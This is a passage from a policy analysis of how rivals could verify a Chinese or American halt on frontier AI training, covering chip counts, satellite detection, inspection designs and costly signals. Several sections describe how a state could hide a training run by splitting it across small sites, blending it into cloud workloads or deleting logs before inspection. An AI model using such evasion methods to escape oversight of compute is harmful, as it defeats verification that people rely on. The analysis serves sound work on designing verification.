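An American slowdown would have similar exemptions. An order addressed to companies might not cover the Energy Department's national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Classified contracts could continue, and American companies could train models in their data centres abroad. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. An American company can challenge such a demand in an independent court, which a Chinese company can't do, but it would have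 no reason to sue if it wanted the contract.

If each government kept its military exemption and promised not to abuse it, each would have to trust the other about its most secret work. A cap on every large training run, military or civilian, would avoid that problem if it applied wherever the chips were. Both militaries could still adapt existing models and improve weapons software without opening that work to the other, but military funding would not exempt frontier training from the cap.

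## What rivals can see of AI development without permission

A rival can start checking a Chinese halt on large training runs without Beijing's help. It can count chips, photograph buildings, spy on companies and test the models they release. These methods give a fair idea of how much AI development China could do, but they are much worse at showing whether it has stopped.

### Counting chips from abroad

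Analysts usually compare chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would match their peak speed. China buys some chips legally, smuggles some, makes some and rents others in foreign data centres.

Legal chip sales are the easiest to count because the seller keeps records. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. But Lian Jye Su of Omdia says in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) that Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Nvidia's sales records therefore miss some of the chips a rival would most want to find.

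Customs records can reveal some of the chip smuggling into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch thinks the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Beijing could weaken the customs comparison by no longer publishing its import figures.

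To estimate how many chips China makes, analysts multiply the number of silicon wafers its factories can process by the number of working chips per wafer. The second number is a trade secret. A wafer with room for 60 chips yields 12 working chips if 20% of them work and 24 if 40% do. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, also limits production. The Hudson Institute reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Outsiders can be confident that the Chinese number is comparatively small. Even if Huawei made two million chips this year, which the Council on Foreign Relations considers a very aggressive assumption, its total output would have only 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

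Rented chips are in principle the easiest for foreign governments to learn about, because the owner of the data centre abroad has a customer list. A SemiAnalysis director expects the new US rule against such rentals to shut out most Chinese laboratories, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Chinese companies are already exploring ways to rent chips in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China.

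Export controls also make China's chips harder to count, because companies that smuggle chips try to avoid the records that legal sales create. Washington now considers some sales of Nvidia's H200, with conditions on the buyer. If it mainly wanted to know where China's chips were, it would have a reason to allow more supervised sales.

### Adding up China's compute

The table combines these sources into a rough total for late 2026, in millions of H100-equivalents.

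| Source of chips | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Bought legally or made in China by the end of 2025 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Made by Huawei in 2026 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Rented abroad in 2026 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **2.3** | **3.4** | **5.2** |

The first row is Epoch's range. Epoch says its median would be about a third of China's total compute, which implies roughly 1.3 million other chips. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips this year. The central figure assumes each is worth half an H100. The low figure also assumes Huawei makes only half its target, and the high figure assumes each chip matches an H100. The Russian site ServerNews attributes the figure of one million rented chips to the Institute for Progress, and the range around it is a guess.

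The total leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers and foreign chips that entered China in 2026. The Institute for Progress, which tries to count everything, estimates 4.6 million.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an earlier estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added up chip supplies and reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In a second analysis, ChinaTalk tried to check this figure by estimating how much work China's chips do. It calculated that chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and model training would need about 558,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, it also arrived at 2.8 million.

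The analysis accepts that the two counts might agree by luck. The second method would give 5.6 million chips if 10% of them were working and 1.9 million if 30% were, and the analysis treats both percentages as plausible.

### How one training run compares

Suppose a frontier training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the threshold in the House bill. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100,000 H100s would finish it in 58 days.

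A secret training run using 100,000 chips would take up about 3% of the central estimate of China's compute. The low and high estimates differ by 2.9 million chips, enough for 29 such runs at once, so a rival can't detect one by looking for chips missing from the national total.

Knowing how many chips China has helps a rival judge the danger of a hidden project. The project can't use more chips than that, and slow domestic production limits how quickly China could replace any that inspectors or sanctions took out of use. A rival that knows this might estimate a longer breakout time than if it assumed China had unlimited hardware.

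### Finding the buildings

Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, so their cooling equipment is the easiest feature to recognise from above. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, work out how this changes with size.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very little, because the building needs only about 2,000 square metres |
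| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any business, since the chips fit in a 12-metre container |

The conclusion that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 MW, if nobody is hiding them, rests on a single open study. The study used a program to pick out data centres, which found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better.

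A frontier run on 100,000 chips in one place would therefore be hard to hide, although Koopmanschap and Barten say that no one can be fully confident that a site of that size doesn't exist. A breach of the House bill's threshold would be much easier to hide, because a thousand chips could cross it in under four months.

In an open country, analysts can check a satellite image against building permits and company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because such documents aren't enough alone. An opaque state publishes fewer such documents, so analysts find it harder to identify a building that doesn't already look like a data centre.

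Infrared images can show whether a site's cooling equipment is giving off heat, and so whether the site is active. If Beijing announced that a large site had shut down, a warm roof would be good evidence against the claim. But most sites would stay open after a halt, and their chips would still give off heat.

Electricity data have similar limits. Steady power use day and night distinguishes data centres from most commercial buildings, but not from cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A foreign government would also have to steal the meter readings or trust the Chinese grid companies to provide them. National totals are no use either, because a 100 MW site running all year would account for less than one ten-thousandth of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China uses annually.

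Orders for transformers, generators and large chillers could reveal a new site before it opens, giving a rival more time to respond. But China makes this equipment itself, so foreign suppliers' records would cover only part of the market. Factories and hospitals also use it. Order records would therefore be more useful for confirming a suspected site than for finding an unknown one.

### Staff and ordinary intelligence

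A hidden project needs good researchers, and rivals can notice their absence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

Today a rival could watch for Chinese AI researchers who stop publishing, leave their companies or no longer attend foreign conferences. Many would have innocent reasons, since companies increasingly keep their methods secret and an honest halt would also reduce publications. It would be more suspicious if a group with similar skills, such as people who run very large clusters, disappeared from public view at the same time.

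Spies and hackers can learn what a building is used for, which photographs can't show. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers. Similar access to a Chinese AI company might reveal logs of its computing jobs or an order exempting one laboratory from a halt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists national intelligence among its six main layers of verification because it could expose a breach of almost any restraint. The paper calls this layer's effectiveness "unclear" and notes that third parties would have trouble checking the results.

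If a government had to justify ending its own slowdown, it might have to choose between exposing an intelligence source and asking other countries to trust its accusation against a rival. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute in foreign countries without those countries' cooperation.

### Work that leaves little trace

Algorithmic research can need very little compute. A small team running tests on a few hundred chips might find a training method that halves the cost of the next large model. A rival would probably learn of it only after a company published the method or used it in a product.

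Post-training can also be done with few chips. DeepSeek reported using 512 chips for about twelve days of reinforcement learning to turn an existing model into R1, its first well-known reasoning model. At the ratio in the table, those chips would draw about half a megawatt. Post-training at the frontier has grown a great deal since then, but a state could still do a lot to improve its models this way at sites too small for satellites to detect reliably.

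Operators could in principle split a frontier training run on 100,000 chips over a hundred sites of 1,000, each with cooling equipment like a supermarket's. The run would be slower because the sites would exchange data over slower connections. It would also need more staff, which increases the chance of a leak.

A secret training run may be easiest to hide in an ordinary cloud data centre, where it would look from outside like a customer's work. If ChinaTalk's figures are right and 20% of 2.8 million chips are in use at any moment, a secret run on 100,000 idle chips would raise that share to less than 24%. The plausible range is already 10% to 30%, so outsiders would not notice the difference.

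*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on research, some of which are meant to expose covert projects. It ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits, so a rival couldn't get a value of d from the list.

### The chances of finding a hidden project

Published estimates are more informative about how large a hidden project could be than about how quickly a rival would find it. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that analysts could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million untraced, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

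A supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence, if it started diverting chips a year before an agreement took effect and the United States carried out the plan's policies competently. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It is so large because the plan assumes that the world will have far more chips by then. The same percentages of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 20,000 to 280,000, so a frontier run on 100,000 would fall within the range.

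These figures cover only the initial diversion. One of the project's members says they don't account for later detection, and the group admits that its members had different intuitions about covert projects. Without the plan's tracking policies, a rival should expect that China could hide more.

No one has a tested estimate of how quickly a rival would find a secret AI project. An employee's tip could expose it within a week, but a project hidden in a cloud data centre might go undetected for years.

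A smaller project gives a rival more time to detect it. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute would slow AI-driven research about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If a project using all of China's compute could catch up with halted American companies in six months, and the same slowdown applied to catching up, a hidden project using a tenth of that compute would need about three years, or 21 months to four years across the interval. A rival with a 5% chance of detecting the project each month would have a 26% chance of finding it in six months and an 84% chance in three years. But the slowdown estimate is uncertain, and a method stolen or copied from abroad could let the project catch up sooner.

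### Why model releases mislead

A rival can best measure what Chinese developers can do by looking at their models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares the leading models on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. The best American model scores 65 and the best Chinese model 47. Part of the gap appeared when Artificial Analysis changed its tests, so a rival comparing scores over time would need to check that they came from the same version of the index.

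Analysts often turn such scores into a time lag by asking how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk puts Chinese models six to seven months behind on this measure. It relies on Epoch's average of about seven months, which is based on public release dates. ChinaTalk's analyst adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

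If Chinese companies could not follow American work closely, the lag would be 13 to 14 months. The analysis reaches this figure by building on work by the Institute for Progress:

1. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including rented chips.
2. The past relationship between compute and ability suggests that this should give them a lead of about 13 months.
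3. Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, judging by published experiments and other scarce evidence.

The 6.5-month estimate is uncertain, and ChinaTalk says it may be too low. Chinese companies also save money by waiting until American developers have proved a method or training data have become cheaper. The analysis calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to avoid the wind. Some of the evidence on distillation comes from Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter controls on China.

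The expected lead also depends on the compute estimate. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, a 13-month lead works out at a little over three months per doubling. The highest estimate of China's compute in the table above is 2.3 times the lowest, a difference that would change the expected lead by nearly four months.

A rival might mistake improvement that came from copying its models for a breach of the halt. American companies can detect some copying in their own records. Anthropic reported in September that a campaign it attributed to Alibaba had made 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. But resellers in China disguise where many requests come from, so the companies can't be sure they see all the copying.

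Rivals could also make the opposite mistake. If American companies slowed down too, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would progress more slowly, whether or not Beijing had ordered a halt. New American defences against distillation may have the same effect. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways round them.

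A gap in Chinese releases can have causes other than a halt. Zhipu has reportedly delayed its models because it has fewer advanced chips to train them on. A company could also finish a model and keep it, as American companies often do. Suppose a rival is 40% confident in a halt and then sees no important Chinese releases for six months. If the rival would expect such a gap 90% of the time after a real halt, and 70% of the time if the government was instead stockpiling models or short of chips, its confidence should rise only to 46%.

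## What inspectors could check inside data centres and AI companies

A rival can estimate from outside how many chips China has, but not what they are being used for. Inspectors inside a data centre could find out. No country has ever let a rival inspect its AI companies, so proposals for such inspections rest on engineering arguments and experience with other technologies.

### Whole-lab inspection

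The simplest proposal is whole-lab inspection, which AI Frontiers described in August 2026. American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies, and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. They could walk around offices and data centres, question staff, and read the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but couldn't change anything. The companies would need little new equipment because they already log the jobs that run on their chips, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes to make training data.

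Suppose both governments have banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the House bill. An American inspector at a company in Shenzhen finds a booking of 10,000 chips for 14 days, labelled as answering customers' questions. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, the job could have used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would break the ban if it was really a training run.

An inspector would start with the records of chip activity. Customers send fewer questions at night, and a small group of chips can answer each one without the others. A training run keeps all its chips busy day and night, and they constantly exchange data. If 10,000 chips ran at full capacity for two weeks while few requests came in, the operator's claim that they were serving customers is probably false.

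The inspector would then read the code that the job ran. Training code regularly saves copies of the model's weights in case something fails, so the company's storage should hold these copies. The inspector could ask the engineer who started the job what it was for, ask a colleague the same question separately, and compare their answers with the messages they sent that fortnight. A visit to the data centre would show whether the chips in the log exist and whether the log omits any.

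The job might be innocent, perhaps a test of a new cluster. Inspectors could probably confirm this from the code and its output within days, whereas the disturbance near Novaya Zemlya took years to explain. Without quick answers, false alarms could wreck an honest halt.

The same access would let inspectors check limits on AI research, which satellites can't do. They could rank a company's computing jobs by how many chips each used and ask what the biggest ones were for. They could also look at the data used in post-training to see which skills the company was trying to improve.

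Whole-lab inspection would cost little compared with AI chips. The INF Treaty allowed up to thirty inspectors at a missile plant. Placing that many at each of ten AI companies would cost $90 million a year, assuming a guessed $300,000 per inspector. A hundred thousand H100 chips cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each.

The main drawback for the host would be the loss of secrets, because an inspector who followed up the Shenzhen job would learn a good deal about how the company trains its models. AI Frontiers argues that this would change little, since staff move between companies and states can already steal AI research through spies and hacking. That argument is reasonable for training methods but weaker for other things an inspector might find, such as contracts with the PLA or smuggled chips.

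Inspectors would also depend on records that the company keeps. A company acting with its government's help might leave a computing job out of its logs. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could use the company's AI agents to search its files, but they would then rely on the company for both the records and the search. They would do better to bring their own AI system.

### Checking chips without reading the code

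Other designs try to give a rival the same assurance while showing it much less. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four checks:

- The host describes its declared computing work accurately.
- That work obeys the rules.
- The host's known data centres do no undeclared work.
- The host has no hidden data centres.

A cheating state would try to get past the weakest check, so the overall chance of detection, d, is roughly that check's chance of catching it. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheating at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, d is about 0.3.

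Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks. Three rely on technology: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

**Security features in chips.** A chip can block any basic software that an agreed authority has not approved. The approved software could make the chip sign a record of each job, such as a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. The code and data could stay encrypted, so the rival would see only the certificate.

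Existing chips are probably not secure enough for this. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Each government would also have to trust chips from the other side's suppliers, such as Nvidia or Huawei. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. By the earlier central estimate, China has the equivalent of about 2.4 million H100s at home. Replacing those at the same price would cost roughly $70 billion.

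Sealed network taps could record a random sample of the data passing between chips and check whether it matches the work the host has declared. Taps on the links between server racks would be fairly easy to add but would miss much of the traffic. Capturing all of it would require redesigning hardware that manufacturers often package with the chips.

A power meter can show roughly how hard the chips are working, and inspectors can then check whether the declared jobs account for all of that work. Over 90 days, a data centre with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days. A frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use 5.8 million of them, which would be hard to hide. A run at the House bill's threshold would use about 116,000, or 1.3%, so inspectors would miss it if their accounting could be wrong by 5%.

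Trusted chips could test whether the declared jobs are genuine by repeating random pieces of them and comparing the results. Sixty random checks would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one false piece if 5% of the pieces were false, but only a 45% chance if 1% were. A host might also invent results that pass the comparison, and researchers are still working on tests to catch this.

**Slower connections.** Scher and Thiergart list another method that needs no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need only to count chips and check the wiring. Smaller training jobs would still be possible. DeepSeek used 512 chips for twelve days to do the reinforcement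 learning that produced R1, and a single group of 128 chips working as efficiently could repeat it in 48 days.

The same catalogue includes a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and check the chip's memory against the declared job, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

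**A trusted data centre.** Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre that both governments have checked, where computers could examine one side's secrets without showing them to the other. Baker and colleagues describe how rivals might share control of one. The inspecting country would supply the chips and guard the inner room, so the host couldn't tamper with the test. The host would control the outer room, where it could search people leaving, block radio signals and limit how much data went out. The host would load its models, code and logs, the chips would run an agreed test, and only the result would leave the building, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

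Such a centre can test only what the host brings to it. Inspectors would still need meters or taps in the host's ordinary data centres to learn whether anything was missing, so Harack and colleagues' scheme includes monitoring hardware there. In a small trial, Britain's AI Security Institute used security features in existing chips to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. Anthropic volunteered, so the trial did not show whether such tests would work with a host that was trying to deceive the testers.

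**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Inspectors could ask staff questions within an agreed scope, and employees could view some of their employer's declarations and report any that were false. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, so large projects have many possible witnesses. The number of witnesses will fall as AI systems take over more of the work.

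| Design | What goes in | What the rival learns | What stays secret | Readiness and main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection | Foreign staff with read-only access | Nearly everything the company does | Very little | Ready now; costs the host its secrets |
| Security features in chips | Approved software on every chip | A signed record of each job | Models, data and code | Years away; may need new chips |
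| Network taps | Sealed devices on the connections | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Models, data and code, if the devices don't leak | Full version needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and re-running | Power readings and samples of jobs | Whether declared jobs explain the power used | Code and data, if trusted chips do the re-running | Unsolved problems; perhaps a sensor for every chip |
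| Slower connections | Changes to the wiring | How many chips there are and how they connect | Models, data and code | Small changes to existing technology; the site can't train large models |
| Trusted data centre | The host's models, code and logs | The result of an agreed test | Everything else | A few years; a new secure building |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff time and protected contact | What staff know and will say | Matters outside the agreed questions | Ready now; staff may face punishment |

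### What an opaque host controls

Most of these designs assume that inspectors can get to the site, plug in their equipment and talk to staff. In an opaque state, the government being inspected controls all of this.

The host state can refuse a visa to the one expert who would recognise a disguised training run. It can send escorts everywhere with the inspectors, which is normal in nuclear arms control but also lets the host see whom the inspectors spoke to and what they looked at. A power cut or a week of "maintenance" could shut down cameras and meters, and the inspectors couldn't know what the chips did in the meantime. Translators supplied by the host could soften an engineer's answer or leave out an awkward message.

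Staff have the most to lose from interviews with inspectors. China widened its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 to cover any documents or data related to national security, so an engineer who told a foreigner about a secret training run could face prosecution even if Beijing had promised immunity. The police could also question the engineer's parents, or an employer could dismiss the engineer's spouse, without anyone mentioning the interview.

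Chinese officials have restricted foreign investigators before. In early 2021 a team convened by the World Health Organization visited Wuhan to study the origins of Covid-19. One of its members, Dominic Dwyer, said the team asked for raw data on 174 early patients and received only a summary. The comparison is imperfect because the team had no inspection rights. But a summary of a computing log would be nearly useless to an inspector, because the evidence of cheating would be in the details.

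Even an honest government that fears spies would vet inspectors' visas and send escorts with them, so a good agreement would let inspectors do their job under those restrictions.

### Making obstruction harder

**Random selection.** If inspectors choose sites at random, the host can't steer them away from violations. Suppose China declared 200 data centres and inspectors could visit 20 a year. If a banned training run took place at one site, they would have a 10% chance of visiting it. If the operators split the run among 20 sites, the inspectors would have an 89% chance of visiting at least one. Splitting a run makes it harder for satellites to find but easier for random inspections, provided that it uses declared sites.

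INF Treaty inspections worked with 16 hours' notice because nobody can hide a missile base overnight, but a data centre manager can stop a job and delete its log in minutes. Inspectors would therefore need a copy of each log, made as the computers wrote it and kept in storage that neither side could alter alone. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Tsinghua University researcher Dong (2026) proposes similar records for AI systems in use, which would reveal any tampering and show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did.

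**Foreign-held equipment.** Inspectors could bring their own cameras and power meters, with batteries in case the power is cut. The host would worry that these contained hidden microphones or transmitters. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published designs, keep the devices off the internet, and let the host take apart a random sample. If inspectors brought ten identical meters and one hid a transmitter, a host that took apart five at random would have a 50% chance of finding it.

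**Interviews abroad.** In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to take scientists and their families out of the country for interviews. None had left when the inspectors withdrew the following March. Accepting would have shown Saddam's police that a scientist had something to tell. Inspectors could reduce this risk by interviewing everyone on a team, or a random sample, so that attending an interview revealed nothing. But few people could bring all their relatives, and the state could threaten those who stayed.

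**Undeclared sites.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes challenge inspections, in which one country demands to see a suspicious site in another. China has accepted such inspections for chemical weapons by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though the host may cover up unrelated equipment. No member is known to have used this right, so nobody can say how China would respond.

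A right to visit undeclared sites would help a rival more than better checks at declared ones. If a rival is 40% confident in a halt and its weakest check has a 30% chance of catching a cheat, finding nothing raises its confidence to 49%. Perfect monitoring at declared sites would not change that figure while hidden sites remained the weakest point. If challenge inspections of undeclared sites doubled the chance of catching a hidden project to 60%, finding nothing would raise the rival's confidence to 63%. Inspectors would still need satellites, chip records or an informant to know where to look.

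**Switching off.** A host might refuse entry to a building for good military reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find something ambiguous could demand a temporary pause of the computers involved. Inspectors could use a meter on the power line to confirm from outside that the computers had stopped running, without learning what they were for. The pause would set back a cheat's training run, though an honest host would also lose some computing time. This wouldn't work for a building the host couldn't safely shut down, such as one that ran its air defences.

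### How little nuclear inspectors see in China

China already admits some international inspectors. In 1985 it surprised other governments by offering to open some of its civilian nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to make such an offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. IAEA records show that the agreement took effect in September 1989.

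The inspections cover very little. China had more than 40 power reactors in 2019, but Hiroshima for Peace, a website that tracks nuclear disarmament, lists only one under IAEA safeguards that year, along with one research reactor and one enrichment plant. The IAEA doesn't publish how many inspections it carries out in the nuclear powers.

For 2022, IAEA (2023) found no sign that any of the five nuclear powers had withdrawn material from the selected facilities without declaring it. This finding doesn't cover the rest of China's nuclear industry, and it doesn't need to, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows China to have nuclear weapons.

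Countries without nuclear weapons accept much more inspection. They declare all their nuclear material, and most have also signed an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* explains that if a country cooperates fully with both, the IAEA can conclude that all its nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. A country can end this wider access, as Iran did when it stopped applying its protocol in February 2021.

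China's record suggests that it can host foreign inspectors for decades at places it has chosen to open. An AI agreement on the same pattern might open three data centres and leave hundreds closed. A rival would learn that those three were complying but would gain little confidence in the halt as a whole. An AI halt would need something closer to the inspection rules for countries without nuclear weapons, which China has never had to accept.

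### Should inspectors wait for better technology?

AI Frontiers argues that a slowdown needs no new technology, because people could enforce even detailed limits by reading logs and walking around data centres. Scher and Thiergart partly agree. They think most verification tools need years of research, but that more access can often make up for missing technology, and that inspectors could start counting chips immediately.

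Sceptics reply that no government would grant that much access until it had tools that protected its secrets. Those tools are not yet reliable against a state determined to defeat them, so on this view an agreement may be years away. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that an agreement might have to cover the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies.

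The sceptics also doubt that human inspectors could catch a skilled cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a scheme for auditing AI companies. The scheme's top level includes short-notice visits and hardware tests meant to expose active deception, but its designers say this level is not yet feasible.

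The two sides disagree more about how much access a government would allow than about what inspectors could see. AI Frontiers assumes political will and points out that American and Soviet inspectors entered each other's missile bases, though even the Americans resisted opening some other sites. It says little about a government that agrees to inspections and then obstructs them.

What inspectors could check also depends on the kind of halt. For a cap on large training runs, they could begin by counting chips, reading power meters and checking connections, all without reading any code. These checks would miss small violations, but a government might accept them fairly soon. For a limit on AI that does AI research, the only method that is ready is reading logs and questioning staff, which exposes the most secrets.

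Some Chinese researchers want the more private tools. Dong argues that the United States and China should build ways to check AI systems now instead of waiting until they trust each other, and that independent checks should not expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong writes mainly about testing models before release and says the work is at an early stage. In November, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study of the subject in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

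The governments have not yet discussed inspections, at least in public. Before the November summit, Bessent said the two sides would discuss sharing ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Shared testing methods would help inspectors later, but would not give them the right to enter a data centre. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the summit's pledge on military AI, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

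## Costly steps a state could take to prove it has slowed

A state that refuses inspectors can still take a step that would not be worthwhile for a cheating government. Game theorists call such a step a costly signal. It works only if an honest state loses less by taking the step than it gains by being believed, and a deceiver loses more than it gains.

Suppose a government announces a halt. Being believed is worth 6 to it if it is honest and 10 if it is lying, because a liar keeps advancing while its rival slows down. Either kind of government would lose 5 by cancelling its orders for new chips, so both would cancel them and the rival would learn nothing. An honest government would lose 2 by putting its chips under joint guard, since it wasn't going to train on them anyway. A liar would lose 12, because its secret project needs them, so only the honest government would accept the guards.

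A more expensive sacrifice would not help if it cost both the same. If cancelling the orders cost 8, an honest government would keep them, because being believed is worth only 6 to it, but a liar would still cancel. The step has to cost a liar more than an honest government, and that difference can disappear. If a liar could move two-thirds of its secret work to unguarded chips, the guards would cost it only 4, and it would accept them too.

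A rival would know these costs only roughly. If it was 40% confident that a government was honest, and thought that 90% of honest governments and 20% of liars would accept joint guards, its confidence should rise to 75% after seeing the government accept them.

A slowdown proposal is weak evidence of the proposer's good faith if it puts much of the burden on the other side. Beijing dismissed Amodei's September plan, which would also tighten chip controls on China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

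### Four ways to pay

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costly signals by whether the state incurs the cost now or later and whether that cost depends on what it does afterwards.

| Kind | When the state pays | Effect of keeping its word | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public promise to cap training runs |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Cancelling chip orders and losing the deposits |
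| Installment costs | Later | None | Running a system every year that accounts for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | Depositing chips abroad, to forfeit if it cheats |

The installment example comes from Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's 2023 brief for CSET. Their own example of a reducible cost is investing in AI models whose workings people can understand, which is expensive at first but can bring benefits later.

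Quek developed the scheme for threats of war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, President Kennedy moved military families out of the American base at Guantanamo. This was a reducible cost because it was a nuisance at the time but would have made a war less harmful to the United States. A state that promises restraint has to do the reverse, by raising the penalty for breaking its word or lowering the burden of keeping it.

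In December 2017 Quek asked 1,707 American adults to rate, from 0 to 6, how likely an unnamed country was to carry out a threat of war over a piece of territory. When the signal was a sunk cost, the average rating was 3.42 with no cost, 2.99 with a small cost and 4.27 with a large one. Tied hands and installment costs followed the same pattern, with a small cost no more convincing than none. Reducible costs were the exception, with ratings rising from 3.11 with no cost to 4.04 with a small cost and 4.95 with a large one. Quek suggests that people find it reasonable to believe a state that can recover its costs by following through.

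Other evidence on sunk costs is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Quek, players were as likely to give way without a sunk-cost signal as with one. But Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a country's resolve. All these studies concern threats, and a foreign ministry might judge a promise to stop AI training differently.

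### Why spending money may prove nothing

Patell and Guest apply the four kinds to an American promise not to use an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten other countries' survival. They leave open how other countries would need to adapt their ideas, but much of their reasoning also applies to a Chinese halt.

In their model, a state is about to gain such an advantage, and its rival must decide whether to attack first. Each side would lose c in an attack. A restrained state would gain nothing by exploiting its advantage, while an aggressive one would gain V. Being believed is therefore worth c to a restrained state, which avoids the attack, and c + V to an aggressive one. If c is 6 and V is 4, these are the 6 and 10 of the earlier example. An aggressive state would match any sunk or installment cost that a restrained state was willing to bear, so in this model the rival can't use either kind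 of cost to tell them apart.

Tied hands and reducible costs can work because the penalty falls only on a state that breaks its promise. If the penalty were 5, an aggressive state that stood to gain 4 by breaking its promise would keep it. The rival could then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of state it faced.

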